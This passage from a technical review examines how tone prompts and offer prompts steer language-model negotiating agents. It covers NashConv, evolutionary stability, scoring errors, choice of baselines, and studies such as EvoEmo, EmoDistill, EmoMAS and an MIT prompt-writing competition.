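| Each calm half the time | 75% | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Both assertive | 0% | 0 | 0 | 2 |

NashConv therefore does not measure how good an outcome is. It is 2 both when the two players do well and when they get nothing. It is 0 in the lopsided deals where either Bob or Suzy takes 4 of the 5 points.

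*Extensive-Form Regret Minimization for Negotiation Games* (Hagan, 2026), a Brown University thesis, defines a measure for each sense of stability. For variation, Hagan uses the variance of each player's expected payoff over the last five measurements during training. This is close to the first sense, but it measures variation within one training run, not between runs. Hagan considers NashConv most useful in zero-sum games. For bargaining, he prefers to measure the distance from a correlated equilibrium, in which a mediator recommends a move to each player and neither gains by ignoring the advice.

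The two-tone game shows why. Suppose a mediator picks one of the three pairs of tones that lead to a deal, each with probability 1/3, and tells each player only its own tone. A player told to be assertive knows that the other was told to be calm, so it does best by complying. A player told to be calm doesn't know the other's tone, and would earn 2 on average whichever tone it used. Neither player gains by disobeying, every negotiation ends in a deal, and each player earns 2.67 on average.

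If there is no mediator and each player is independently calm two thirds of the time, one negotiation in nine fails, each player's average payoff drops to 2.44, and NashConv is 0.44. CFR also gives each player a separate average strategy, so Gemp and colleagues have to measure how far those strategies are from a Nash equilibrium.

### The solver against "any"

Gemp and colleagues report NashConv and a gain for each of their three subjects, averaged over 200 generated games. The gain is how much a player's payoff increases when it follows the solver instead of the uninformative instruction "any", while the other player stays with "any".

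| Game | NashConv | Gain over "any" | Gain ÷ half of NashConv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 0.024 | 0.106 | 8.8 |
| Scheduling a meeting | 0.010 | 0.037 | 7.4 |
| Trading fruit | 0.009 | 0.038 | 8.4 |

Half of NashConv is the average amount one player could still gain by deviating. The last column, calculated here from the other two, compares the gain with that amount and doesn't depend on the payoff units. The comparison is rough because one gain is against an opponent on "any" and the other is against an opponent who follows the solver. Still, the gain from using the solver's strategies against an unsteered opponent is several times what a player could gain by abandoning them.

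From these two numbers, Gemp and colleagues argue that the solver's strategies are evolutionarily stable, an idea from the biologist John Maynard Smith. Imagine a large population in which everyone plays strategy s, and write u(x, y) for what x earns against y. The strategy s is evolutionarily stable if, for every other strategy t, one of these holds:

- u(s, s) > u(t, s)
- u(s, s) = u(t, s) and u(s, t) > u(t, t)

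In either case, a few players who adopt t earn less than everyone else and die out.

A NashConv near 0 means that no strategy earns much more against s than s itself does. A positive gain means that u(s, any) > u(any, any), which is the final inequality for a single rival. Together, these imply that players who use the solver could spread through a population of "any" players, and that no rival on the list would do much better once solver players had taken over.

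This falls a little short of evolutionary stability. The final inequality has to hold for every rival that ties with s, but Gemp and colleagues test only whether it holds for "any" such rival. A rival with an advantage of even 0.005 would also spread, though slowly. Finally, the definition assumes interchangeable players, but Bob and Suzy hold different fruit.

A bigger problem is that an evolutionarily stable strategy can leave everyone worse off. In the two-tone game, being calm half the time fully passes Maynard Smith's test for evolutionary stability, and its NashConv is 0. Against a calm opponent, this strategy earns 3.5, while a baseline player who is always calm earns 3, so the gain is 0.5. Despite these excellent scores, when both players switch from the baseline to this strategy, each earns 2 instead of 3, and a quarter of their negotiations fail.

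To rule this out, an experimenter also needs to compare two steered players with two unsteered ones. The gain over "any" does not provide this comparison because only one player is steered. Gemp and colleagues warn more generally in their ethics statement that strategic agents can produce poor outcomes for the group.

NashConv and the gain also apply only to the instructions on the list. When Gemp and colleagues let the list grow in a fruit game, the equilibrium shifted towards assertive, angry and enthusiastic tones, two of which were not on the original list.

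### Errors in the scoring

Gemp and colleagues measured the errors of the language model that calculates the payoffs, as a share of the payoff range, the difference between the highest and lowest possible payoff. These are the figures for the larger of the two PaLM 2 models they tested:

| How the negotiation ended | Meetings | Fruit |
|---|---|---|
| Valid deal | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Rejection | 0.02 | 0.01 |
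| No conclusion | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Average | 0.07 | 0.06 |

The smaller model did far worse, with average errors of 0.29 for meetings and 0.55 for fruit. Even the larger model's errors were greatest when there was a valid deal, which is when the exact payoff matters most.

The average error of 0.06 and the fruit gain of 0.038 may be in different units and so not directly comparable. The errors are shares of the payoff range, while the published gains have no stated unit. Debate payoffs are 0 or 1, so a gain of 0.106 in debate amounts to roughly 11 more wins in every 100 debates. A fruit trade can give one player 3 and the other −3. OpenSpiel, the software library that Gemp and colleagues use to solve their games, keeps payoffs in each game's own units, such as −1 to 1 in tic-tac-toe and −13 to 13 in a small poker game.

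The typical error on a single ending is larger than the average fruit gain, whether the gain is in the game's own units or the researchers rescaled the payoffs to run from 0 to 1. In the game's units, Bob would gain about a twenty-sixth of a blueberry per trade, since a blueberry is worth 1 to him. Payoffs run from −3 to 3, so an error of 6% of the range would be 0.36, more than nine times the gain. If the payoffs were rescaled, the gain is about 4% of the range and the error 6%.

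The gain could still be real, because random errors shrink when averaged. Over 200 independent games, an error of 0.06 per game would leave an uncertainty of about 0.06/√200 = 0.004 in the average. On the rescaled reading, the fruit gain would be about nine times this uncertainty. On the reading in the game's own units, the uncertainty would be 0.025 and the gain only one and a half times as large.

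Averaging helps less when the solver relies on the faulty scores. Suppose Bob is choosing the tone of the last message and all four tones are equally good. The solver scores two letters for each tone, and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.06. The average for a tone then has an error of about 0.042, and the highest of the four averages will be too high by about 0.044 on average. The solver would pick that tone and appear to gain about 0.044, although the true gain is zero.

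This calculation is crude because real errors are concentrated in certain endings, and choosing an earlier message involves averaging over many more scores. But the false gain is as large as the gain reported for fruit or meetings, and it would recur in every game, so running 200 games would not remove it.

Some scoring errors are also far from random. In the transcript where Elroy offers an apple he doesn't have, the players never reach a deal, so both should get 0. The scoring model instead scored a trade of six kiwis for four blueberries that never happened. It also used John's value for the blueberries, 1 each, instead of Elroy's, 3 each, and gave Elroy −2. If one tone leads to such endings more often than another, the solver will count the scoring error as a real advantage or disadvantage of that tone.

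A better test would let the solver choose its strategy using one set of letters and measure the gain on new letters with a different scorer. For meetings, once someone had identified the agreed day, a short program could look up its value. Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem by giving the price its own field, so the payoff can be calculated by subtraction.

### Kinds of baseline

The measured gain also depends on the baseline prompt. Comparing against "Any" is strict because only one line of the prompt changes, but that line still mentions tone. An emotion-free baseline either omits the line or asks for neutral wording. Omitting it gives a cleaner test, because asking for neutral wording is itself a tone prompt and may make the model colder than it would otherwise be.

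A fixed tone is a harder baseline to beat. It keeps one instruction from the same list throughout, so it tests whether choosing again at every turn improves the result. In the two-tone game, the half-and-half player earns 3.5 against a calm opponent, while a player who is always calm earns 3 and one who is always assertive earns 4. The equilibrium strategy protects a player against opponents who adapt, but it can earn less than a fixed tone when they don't. Researchers who claim a benefit from a tone policy, meaning a rule that picks the tone at each turn, should therefore compare it with the best fixed tone on the list.

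With a more complicated agent, a researcher can create a baseline by removing one part and keeping the rest. Kong and colleagues did this with TACTIC by clearing what it had learned after each five-year run. They tested both versions over 20 consecutive runs, with three random seeds. The full version improved from 58.2 in the first three runs to 73.2 in the last three, while the version with its memory cleared improved from 58.4 to 65.2. Nearly half of the full version's 15-point gain must therefore have a cause other than learning, such as chance or easier conditions in later runs.

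An advantage of scripted bargainers is that they stay the same when language models change. Zhang and colleagues include three, which concede at fixed rates of 1%, 10% and 30%. They also script the opponent, a program with a hidden price limit, a level of urgency and a conciliatory, neutral or aggressive stance. Every agent plays the same 1,800 negotiations against it.

Because the researchers know the opponent's rules, they can calculate the best strategy against it and use that as a ceiling. They then find out why an agent falls short of it by giving the agent more information in two steps:

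1. They tell it the exact probability of each type of opponent, given the offers and messages so far. Any improvement shows how much it was losing by misreading the opponent.
2. They tell it the opponent's actual type. Any further improvement shows the cost of the uncertainty that even a perfect reader would have had.

If the agent still earns less than the ceiling, it is failing to act well on what it knows. Separating what an agent knows from how well it uses that knowledge would be useful for studying tone prompts, which might help an agent read its opponent or only make it press harder. The ceiling applies only to this scripted opponent, though, and a person or another language model could respond differently.

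A stubborn scripted opponent can also expose weaknesses that don't show up against agreeable ones. In *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*, Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues had nine variants of language models divide items with each other and with simpler agents. They analysed the results as a meta-game, in which a player's only move is to choose which agent will bargain for it. OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o best balanced total gain and fairness, and were the hardest to exploit. A rigid strategy called "Tough" revealed systematic weaknesses in the Gemini and Claude models of the time.

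Smithline and colleagues assess stability in both senses. They measure how much a player would gain from switching to another agent in the equilibrium they find, and they resample their games to estimate how uncertain the results are. They also found that adding strategic guidance to the prompt in steps reduced blatant mistakes. A bare prompt is therefore a weak baseline, since an action prompt might beat it only because the model benefits from almost any kind of guidance.

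Steered and unsteered players should also run on the same model. If a steered agent on a strong model beat an unsteered agent on a weak one, the instruction might have contributed nothing. In *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* (2026), which covers more than 5,000 games among over 30 models, more capable agents raised the total gain but also took more from weaker ones, so switching to a more capable agent did not always benefit both sides. Giving a model more computation for reasoning did not reliably help.

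### People as a baseline

A comparison between models and people is fair only if both play the same game with the same information. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) recruited 216 people to trade coloured chips in groups of three. Green chips were worth 50 cents to everyone, and each player had private values for the other colours. Each player could propose three trades and earned a bonus based on their gains.

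The researchers then ran the same games with groups of GPT-4o agents, groups of Gemini 1.5 Pro agents, and groups of a purpose-built Bayesian program, which updates its estimate of the other players' values after each acceptance or refusal. The players exchanged only offers, with no messages. These are the averages for the version with three colours:

| Group | Share of the largest possible total gain | Proposer's gain per accepted offer | Chips given per chip received in accepted offers |
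|---|---|---|---|
| People | 59% | $1.21 | 1.04 |
| GPT-4o | 62% | $0.44 | 1.77 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42% | $0.33 | 1.39 |
| Bayesian program | 80% | $3.17 | 0.94 |

People and GPT-4o achieved almost the same total, but people tended to swap chips one for one, while GPT-4o offered more chips than it asked for. The other GPT-4o agents usually accepted these offers. Qian and colleagues call this a concessionary posture and suggest that it may come from training on cooperative dialogues. Asking the models to think of three trades and pick the best barely helped, raising GPT-4o from 62% to 64% and Gemini from 42% to 43%.

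The Bayesian program asked for much more, and the other players often refused, but it still achieved the largest total. A refusal does little harm when a game has nine proposals. In the shortest fruit trade, which has only two messages, a refusal would end the negotiation, so asking for that much could lower the program's total.

People played only against people, and GPT-4o only against GPT-4o, so the results do not show how either would do against the other. A generous agent gets back much of what it gives away when its opponents are also generous, but it might not against a tougher opponent.

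Both language models date from 2024, and newer ones may bargain harder, which could change any gain over the "any" baseline. If an unsteered model concedes too much, an instruction to be assertive may help by correcting that habit. With a model that already bargains hard, the same instruction could achieve nothing or lose the player deals. The gains that Gemp and colleagues measured with PaLM 2 may therefore not carry over to current models.

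## Tone prompts

In the fruit trade, Bob's payoff depends only on which fruit changes hands, so a tone prompt can help or hurt him only by changing the deal he gets or his chance of getting one. Experiments have found large effects of both kinds. Some of these effects seem to conflict, partly because the word "tone" is used loosely and partly because most experiments can't show how the tone affected the deal.

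### What counts as a tone

A tone action space is a finite list of tone prompts, T = {t₁, …, tₙ}. When a player picks tone t at information state s, the model writes a message m = f(s, t, z), where z is the random seed. The tone affects payoffs only through the message.

Many published prompts lie somewhere between a tone prompt and an offer prompt.

| What the instruction sets | Example | Effect on the terms |
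|---|---|---|
| Emotion shown | "Use an angry tone" | None stated |
| Personality | "You are an agreeable person" | None stated, though an agreeable person may give way |
| Bargaining stance | "Be firm and resist discounts" | Tells the model how readily to concede |

An emotion can change at every turn, unlike a personality, which normally lasts for the whole negotiation. A stance is close to an offer prompt without the numbers. "You feel angry" is harder to classify because it makes the model play an angry person, who may decide differently as well as write differently.

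Suppose that Bob's agreement rate falls from 90% to 40% when his letters turn angry. This could have happened by any of three routes:

1. His own offers shifted. Told to write angrily, the model asks for four kiwis instead of two.
2. His readiness to walk away shifted. He still asks for two, but when Suzy counters, he ends the talks instead of bargaining on.
3. Suzy reacted. Bob makes the same offers and would accept the same deals, but she dislikes the letter and refuses.

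A tone prompt for Bob might change the outcome of a negotiation by changing his offers or by changing how Suzy reacts to his words. An offer prompt could change his offers more directly, and only Suzy's reaction is an effect of tone on another player. An experimenter can isolate her reaction by fixing Bob's offers in advance and varying only the words around them, or rule it out by showing her only the numbers.

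In an early test on NegotiationArena, the 2024 platform of Bianchi and colleagues, a model that pretended to be desolate and desperate earned 20% more against an ordinary GPT-4. Any of the three routes could explain the gain, because the model kept the persona for the whole game, and the persona may have changed the terms it asked for as well as its tone. The models tested are also several generations old.

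### Angry buyers and happy buyers

*Deal Me Maybe* (Luca, Singh and Lepri, 2026) gave each side of a sale one emotion for the whole negotiation. The buyer and seller could each be neutral, angry, fearful, sad, surprised or happy, which makes 36 pairings. They negotiated over 350 real products, from groceries at $6 to a property at $12.5 million. Only the seller knew the wholesale cost, and only the buyer knew its budget. The same model always played both sides, and five models were tested: GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With two budgets and three repetitions, that makes 378,000 negotiations.

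The neutral condition omits the emotion part of the prompt, so it is a clean baseline. These are the results by the buyer's emotion, averaged over all sellers and models:

| Buyer | Deal | Buyer refused | Ran out of turns | Discount from retail price | Turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angry | 0.39% | 87.19% | 12.42% | 0.0% | 6.1 |
| Fearful | 3.52% | 54.91% | 41.57% | 17.4% | 13.9 |
| Sad | 6.35% | 59.12% | 34.53% | 10.0% | 11.8 |
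| Surprised | 13.09% | 55.73% | 31.18% | 8.0% | 12.7 |
| Neutral | 15.33% | 56.94% | 27.73% | 8.6% | 10.6 |
| Happy | 28.91% | 30.27% | 40.82% | 10.1% | 13.6 |

All the deal rates are low because half of the negotiations had no possible deal. In that half, the buyer's budget was 80% of the wholesale cost, less than the seller could accept. In the other half, the buyer could pay 20% more than the retail price. If every deal came from that half, happy buyers agreed in 58% of the negotiations that could succeed, neutral buyers in 31% and angry buyers in less than 1%. The true figures are slightly lower, because in a few deals the buyer or seller went past their limit.

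Even a 31% agreement rate is low for a buyer with more than enough money. Zhang and colleagues found that leading models now close nearly every profitable deal, so a cheerful tone could raise their agreement rate much less.

The angry buyers refused in 87% of all negotiations. A deal was impossible in half of the negotiations, so even if the buyers refused in all of those, they also refused in at least 74% of the negotiations where they could easily have paid.

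This result might have depended on more than the emotion, because angry agents also received the instruction "Respond firmly; resist aggressive discount requests; reinforce value." That instruction sets a bargaining stance, and it suits a seller better than a buyer, yet Luca and colleagues list no separate version for buyers. When they repeated the experiment with the emotion's name and no such instruction, angry buyers agreed in 0.4% of negotiations and happy buyers in 28.9%, almost the same as before, so naming the emotion was enough to produce the difference.

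A second doubt is whether the referee judged angry buyers correctly. After each buyer message, GPT-4o-mini labels the buyer as having accepted, refused or wanting to continue, and a single "refused" ends the negotiation. An angry complaint about the price could be mislabelled as a refusal. Luca and colleagues compared some labels with those of human annotators, who agreed in roughly 72% to 86% of cases. According to their main text, these figures measure agreement on the emotion, but according to the results table, they measure agreement on whether the buyer had accepted, refused or continued. If the table is right, the referee was wrong fairly often. Average agreement was similar for angry buyers (81%) and neutral ones (82%), so the referee's errors probably don't explain the whole gap, but they could have cut many angry negotiations short.

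When they reached a deal, happy buyers got a discount of 10.1% and fearful buyers 17.4%. Luca and colleagues see this as a trade-off between reaching agreement and bargaining power. But happy buyers reached agreement more often than neutral buyers and also got larger discounts. If a failed negotiation counts as a discount of zero, happy buyers saved 2.9% of the retail price on average, neutral buyers 1.3% and fearful buyers 0.6%. The fearful buyers' larger discounts may also be a selection effect, since a buyer that accepts only one offer in thirty will tend to accept the cheap ones.

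The seller's emotion affected agreement rates less than the buyer's did, partly because only the buyer's messages can end the negotiation. Rates ranged from 6.0% with angry sellers to 18.0% with surprised ones, compared with 12.3% with neutral sellers. When angry sellers did make a sale, their markup over wholesale cost averaged 17.8%, compared with 12.8% for neutral sellers.

The experiment shows the buyer's readiness to walk away most directly. It reveals little about the buyer's own offers, since the program records only the seller's prices. Luca and colleagues report that sellers cut their prices by 12.7% of the retail price per round against angry buyers and 4.5% against happy ones. These figures are weak evidence that anger wins concessions, because the measure divides the average cut in dollars by an average price of about $1.5 million, so a few houses outweigh hundreds of groceries.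 By the same measure, angry sellers conceded fastest of all, although they gave the smallest discounts in completed sales.

The ranking of emotions by agreement rate varied less across models than the size of their effects. Angry buyers agreed in less than 1% of negotiations on every model, and happy buyers in 24% to 34%. The effect of fear varied more, with fearful buyers agreeing in 5.6% of negotiations on Gemini 2.5 Flash but only 0.1% on DeepSeek-R1.

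### A search over sequences of emotions

Yunbo Long, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, has led three projects that search for good tone policies, which can change the emotion at each turn of the negotiation.

In the first, Long, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *EvoEmo*, used an evolutionary search, which keeps the better policies in a population and recombines them. The buyer can be angry, disgusted, fearful, happy, sad, surprised or neutral. Its policy is a table of 7 × 7 probabilities, where the entry in row i and column j is the chance of moving from emotion i to emotion j. The seller has no emotion prompt. The search works as follows:

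1. Create a population of policies, each with several random sequences of emotions.
2. Let each policy bargain. The buyer starts neutral. At each turn, the program draws the next emotion from the row for the current one and adds a line such as "You feel angry" to the prompt.
3. Score the result as b / (1 + ln e), where b is the share of the seller's possible price cut that the buyer won and e is the number of turns. A failed negotiation scores 0.
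4. Pick parents at random, favouring high scores, and carry the best policies over unchanged.
5. Cut two parents' sequences at the same point and swap the ends, then replace a few emotions at random.
6. Count how often each emotion follows each other one in the new sequences, and blend these frequencies into the table.
7. Repeat, in the main experiments five times.

A buyer can score higher by negotiating longer for a lower price, but only up to a point. If a seller asks 100 for an item that cost 60, a buyer who gets it for 80 in six turns has b = 0.5 and scores 0.18. A buyer who takes twelve turns and pays 70 has b = 0.75 and scores 0.22.

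For example, suppose anger occurs ten times in the surviving sequences and happiness follows it six times. The program adds one imaginary count for each of the seven emotions, so it estimates the probability that happiness follows anger as (6 + 1)/(10 + 7) = 0.41. If the old probability was 1/7 and the program weights it equally with the new estimate, the probability in the table rises from 0.14 to 0.28.

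Long and colleagues tested the policies on 20 sales of second-hand goods and housing, using GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 in all nine pairings of buyer and seller. They compared them with an unsteered buyer and with buyers that kept one emotion throughout. The evolved policies saved the most in every pairing, closed nearly every deal and needed fewer rounds. Progress during the search gives an idea of the size of the gain:

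| Rounds of evolution | Saving from the asking price | Deals | Rounds of talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.4% | 90% | 9.5 |
| 3 | 35.4% | 99% | 7.1 |
| 5 | 41.7% | 100% | 6.0 |
| 10 | 40.1% | 100% | 5.5 |

These gains are probably overstated. The researchers tested each policy against the same fixed opponent they had evolved it against. With a population of 20 and five rounds of evolution, the search tries about 100 policies, and the best of them will score well partly by luck. An unsteered buyer would also look better if judged by the best of 100 runs. A fairer test would use products and sellers that were not used in the search.

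It is also unclear whether the learned order of emotions matters. Under the rule Long and colleagues published, the buyer's next emotion depends only on its last one, not on the seller's reply or the price. They also varied how randomly the buyer moves between emotions. The buyer saved 18.1% at the least random setting, 36.7% at a middle one and 41.5% at the most random. Much of the savings may have come from variety, in which case a buyer with emotions chosen at random would have done nearly as well, but the comparison did not include one.

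Buyers that expressed constant anger or disgust often got better prices than buyers with no emotion, but buyers with positive emotions closed more deals. Sellers running on GPT-5-mini conceded more to anger and disgust, those on DeepSeek-V3.1 conceded more to sadness and fear, and those on Gemini 2.5 Pro hardly conceded to any emotion. Since the buyer's prompt was the same for every seller model, these differences suggest that the sellers were reacting to the emotion. They don't prove it, because the buyer's offers also changed freely with the conversation.

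### A selector with 28 emotions

*EmoDistill* (Long, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same group, includes a random baseline. EmoDistill splits the task into choosing an emotion and writing a message that uses it well. It chooses among 28 emotions from an existing list and, unlike EvoEmo, bases the choice on the state of the dialogue.

The selector learns from recorded negotiations. For each of 80 training scenarios, the researchers ran 100 negotiations with a random emotion at every turn, or 8,000 per subject. They scored each negotiation by how far the other side moved towards the agent's target, minus how far the agent retreated, with more weight on early turns. A deal added 2 points and a breakdown subtracted 2. From these scores, the selector estimates Q(s, e), the expected score after showing emotion e in state s, and V(s), the expected score from that state in general.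 In a new negotiation, it picks each emotion with a probability proportional to exp(β(Q − V)). If β is 2, an emotion with Q half a point above V is e¹ ≈ 2.7 times as likely to be picked as one with Q equal to V.

The writing half changes a model's weights, so it goes beyond a tone prompt. Long and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on the best quarter of the recorded turns, then refined the model using scores from a language-model judge.

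Every test used 20 new scenarios in each of four subjects: collecting a debt, agreeing on a rescue time with a disaster victim, scheduling surgery and settling a student's bedtime. Scores run from 0 to 100, and failed talks score 0.

| Agent | Debt | Rescue | Surgery | Bedtime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large model, unsteered | 5.0 | 15.0 | 35.0 | 45.9 |
| Random emotions | 40.6 | 10.0 | 30.0 | 43.8 |
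| Large model, learned emotions | 63.6 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 47.9 |
| Small model, unsteered | 8.8 | 37.9 | 40.3 | 15.0 |
| Small model, learned emotions and fine-tuning | 72.2 | 30.0 | 45.0 | 52.6 |

In debt collection, random emotions raised the score from 5.0 to 40.6, more than half of the learned selector's gain. This assumes that the random-emotion agent ran on the large model, as its similar scores elsewhere suggest. Deals rose from 50% of the talks to 85% with random emotions and 95% with learned ones. These results give some support to the suspicion about EvoEmo that changing the emotion at all can bring much of the benefit.

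The selector made the large model's results worse in the surgery talks. The model reached a deal in all 20 talks with or without the selector, but with it the model scored zero every time. The spread of the unsteered scores fits seven complete successes and 13 zeros, and a drop to no successes is unlikely to be chance. The selector's training rewards closing a deal as well as holding firm, so it may have learned to pick emotions that close deals quickly by conceding everything. The talks did get shorter, from 4.5 rounds to 3.1.

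The fully trained small model did better, but much of its advantage did not come from emotion. Without emotions in either training or use, fine-tuning on good turns still raised the debt score from 8.8 to 55.0, compared with 69.8 with emotions. About three quarters of the gain with emotions therefore came from imitating good bargaining. After the final refinement, the gap was wider, at 72.2 with emotions and 38.4 without, mainly because the version without emotions closed only half of its deals. In surgery, the full system's score of 45.0 fits nine complete successes out of 20, compared with seven for the unsteered large model, a difference that chance could easily produce. In the rescue talks, the full system scored lower than the unsteered small model.

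Results against new opponents were also mixed. In debt talks against DeepSeek-V3, the small model without fine-tuning scored 27.8 unsteered, 32.8 with random emotions and 19.4 with learned ones. Against GPT-4o, learned emotions raised its score from 35.6 to 44.1. The full system scored 68.9 against both, but only 13.3 against a much smaller Qwen model. A policy for choosing emotions seems to carry over poorly to new opponents unless the model has also learned to bargain.

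### Three advisers and a vote

Both methods need many practice negotiations. *EmoMAS* (Long, Liu and Xu, 2026) tried to choose emotions without this practice, using three advisers whose influence changes during the talks. The paper also introduced the rescue, surgery and bedtime scenarios.

The first adviser looks up the counterpart's emotion in a hand-written payoff table. If the counterpart is angry, for example, the table gives the agent 2 points for showing surprise or staying neutral and less for anything else. The second estimates how well each emotion has worked in similar situations and updates the estimates during the negotiation by Q-learning, a standard method of learning from rewards. The third is a language model that rates each emotion for plausibility, appropriateness and strategic value.

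A final step multiplies each adviser's confidence in an emotion by that adviser's weight, then adds up the results for each emotion. Suppose the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The first adviser recommends neutral with confidence 0.6, the second anger with 0.9, and the third sadness with 0.7 and neutral with 0.3. Neutral scores 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.36, anger 0.27 and sadness 0.14, so the agent stays neutral. During a negotiation, advisers gain weight when they agree with the chosen emotion, whether or not it worked. Success affects the weights only after the negotiation ends.

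The payoff table differs from the payoffs in Gemp and colleagues' games. It gives both players 4 points when both express joy and 1 point when both express anger, which is an assumption about how emotions work. An equilibrium of that table would contain no information about the debt or the date of surgery.

These are the outcome scores when GPT-4o-mini negotiated with an ordinary copy of itself, with the percentage of deals in brackets:

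| Agent | Debt | Surgery | Rescue | Bedtime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 14.5 (90%) | 85.7 (86%) | 21.6 (25%) | 57.3 (60%) |
| Prompted to pick its own emotions | 14.5 (90%) | 57.1 (77%) | 22.7 (26%) | 71.3 (75%) |
| Payoff table alone | 14.7 (95%) | 42.8 (45%) | 3.1 (65%) | 52.4 (55%) |
| Q-learning alone | 14.2 (90%) | 8.2 (40%) | 16.8 (40%) | 70.9 (75%) |
| EmoMAS | 14.8 (100%) | 86.4 (84%) | 26.7 (65%) | 75.6 (75%) |

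EmoMAS has the best outcome score in every column, but its lead over the unsteered agent is often tiny. Even in the bedtime talks, where it leads by 18 points, the 95% intervals overlap widely (37 to 77 for the unsteered agent, 57 to 91 for EmoMAS). Asking the model to pick its own emotions was enough to get most of that 18-point gain. The clearest gain is in the rescue talks, where the deal rate rose from 25% to 65%.

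The harm from a bad policy is easier to see. In the surgery talks, Q-learning alone cut the outcome score from 85.7 to 8.2, and the intervals are far apart. Together with EmoDistill's zero on the same subject, this suggests that a tone policy can easily hurt an agent's results more than it helps. EmoMAS avoids the worst of these losses because its other policies can outvote a bad one.

EmoMAS has its strongest result against difficult opponents. When the other side in the surgery talks used deadlines and other pressure, the unsteered agent closed 20% of deals and EmoMAS closed 50%. Here too, the agent's offers, its patience and the opponent's reaction could all have changed, and the experiment cannot separate their effects.

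### Warmth, dominance and personality

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) tests prompts written by entrants in an international competition, whereas experiments with assigned emotions test emotions the researchers chose. Each of the 253 entrants wrote instructions for a negotiating agent, and every agent negotiated with every other. The agents all ran on GPT-4o-mini and bargained over the price of a chair, a rental contract and a job offer. The competition produced more than 180,000 negotiations, and PNAS published the study in 2026.

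GPT-4.5 scored how strongly each prompt stressed warmth, meaning friendliness, sympathy and attention to the other side's needs. Agents with warmer prompts reached more deals, both over the chair and in the talks with several issues to trade off, where they also earned more points overall. When negotiations ended in a deal, however, warm agents earned less and dominant agents earned more. Warmth therefore helped by preventing breakdowns, much as happiness did for the buyers in Luca and colleagues' study.

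MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes two of the entries. "The Art of the Deal" was instructed to use ruthless tactics and care only about winning. Other agents often walked away from it, and it ended up with little. "Therapist 2.0" was instructed to build rapport above all else, then use everything it learned to get "every drop of value" from the deal. It did well at both. Walsh reports in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that warmth was not enough without some push for the agent's own interests.

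In the case of "The Art of the Deal", the counterparts left, so their reaction clearly mattered. But they faced ruthless terms as well as a ruthless manner, and either could have driven them off. The results are also associations, because the competition measured warmth instead of assigning it, and people who write warm prompts may also write more careful ones. The overall winner owed its success largely to step-by-step preparation before each negotiation, which is unrelated to tone.

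*Explicit Cooperation Shapes Human-Like Multi-Agent LLM Negotiation*, a study from the 2025 conference of the Cognitive Science Society, helps to separate the effects of personality and stance. In its role-played negotiations, each side had a fallback if the talks failed. The models' success rate was 50–80% lower without an explicit instruction to cooperate than with one. Among the personality traits given to the models, agreeableness helped marginally and the others had no consistent effect.

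This seems to contradict Luca and colleagues, who changed the deal rate enormously with a single word. But the prompts contain different instructions. "Anger" describes a reaction to the present offer, and refusing the offer is an obvious way to express it. "Agreeable" describes a general character and doesn't specify how to respond to a particular price. An order to cooperate comes closest to stating the decision itself. If this explanation is right, tone prompts work better when they more clearly imply a bargaining move, but such prompts are also less purely about tone.

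### How people respond to anger

The classic experiments on people isolate how a negotiator reacts to the other side's mood. Van Kleef, De Dreu and Manstead (2004), in *The Interpersonal Effects of Anger and Happiness in Negotiations*, had people sell mobile phones over a computer to a buyer that was really a program. The program's offers followed a fixed script, and only its messages about its mood varied. People gave more ground to an angry buyer than to a happy one. A second experiment found that they did so because they took the anger as a sign that the buyer was close to its limit. When the buyer had already made large concessions, its anger had no such effect.

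Models match this in part. In the EvoEmo experiments, constant anger also made GPT-5-mini sellers concede more, but it barely affected Gemini 2.5 Pro sellers. Models and people also seem to like similar negotiators. In the MIT competition, the ratings that agents gave their counterparts correlated at 0.54 with those that people gave.

Luca and colleagues' angry buyers almost always failed, which didn't happen in the human experiment but doesn't contradict it. Van Kleef and colleagues' angry buyer was scripted to keep making offers, while the model buyers were free to act on their anger and walked away. People who show anger to win a concession usually intend to keep negotiating until they get it, but these models seem to have acted out the anger to the point of refusing a deal. Prompting a model buyer for an angry tone while fixing its offers might give it the benefit of anger without the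 walkouts.

A model seller may not reason about anger as people do. *LLM Rationalis?* compares the offers of people with those of four language models. People worked out the other side's position and adapted to it, while the models made offers at the extremes of the possible range, however strong or weak their position was. A seller that makes little effort to guess the buyer's limit has little use for anger as a clue to it. The MIT researchers suspect that a weak position also affects how much tone matters. Jared Curhan, one of them, told Walsh that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, because that side will keep negotiating anyway. Similarly, Van Kleef and colleagues found in later experiments that anger won concessions mainly from people with little power.

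People also react to whether the anger seems real. Côté, Hideg and van Kleef (2013), in *The Consequences of Faking Anger in Negotiations*, found that people made higher demands of someone who only put on an angry face, because they trusted that person less. All of a model's anger comes from an instruction, and another model might learn to discount it for the same reason. The experiments on models don't test this. A simple first test would fix the buyer's offers, vary only its mood, and ask the seller to estimate the buyer's limit after each message.

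## Offer prompts

An offer prompt gives the model the terms to offer, so someone must list the possible terms in advance, and something other than the model must choose from that list.

### Counting the offers

An offer action space contains a proposal for every possible deal, plus moves for accepting and rejecting. If X is the finite set of possible deals, the list is

A = {propose(x) for every x in X} ∪ {accept, reject}

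A player can accept only after the other side has made an offer. Rejecting can mean making a counteroffer, which keeps the talks going, or leaving, which gives both sides their no-deal payoff. Many designs have a separate move for leaving.

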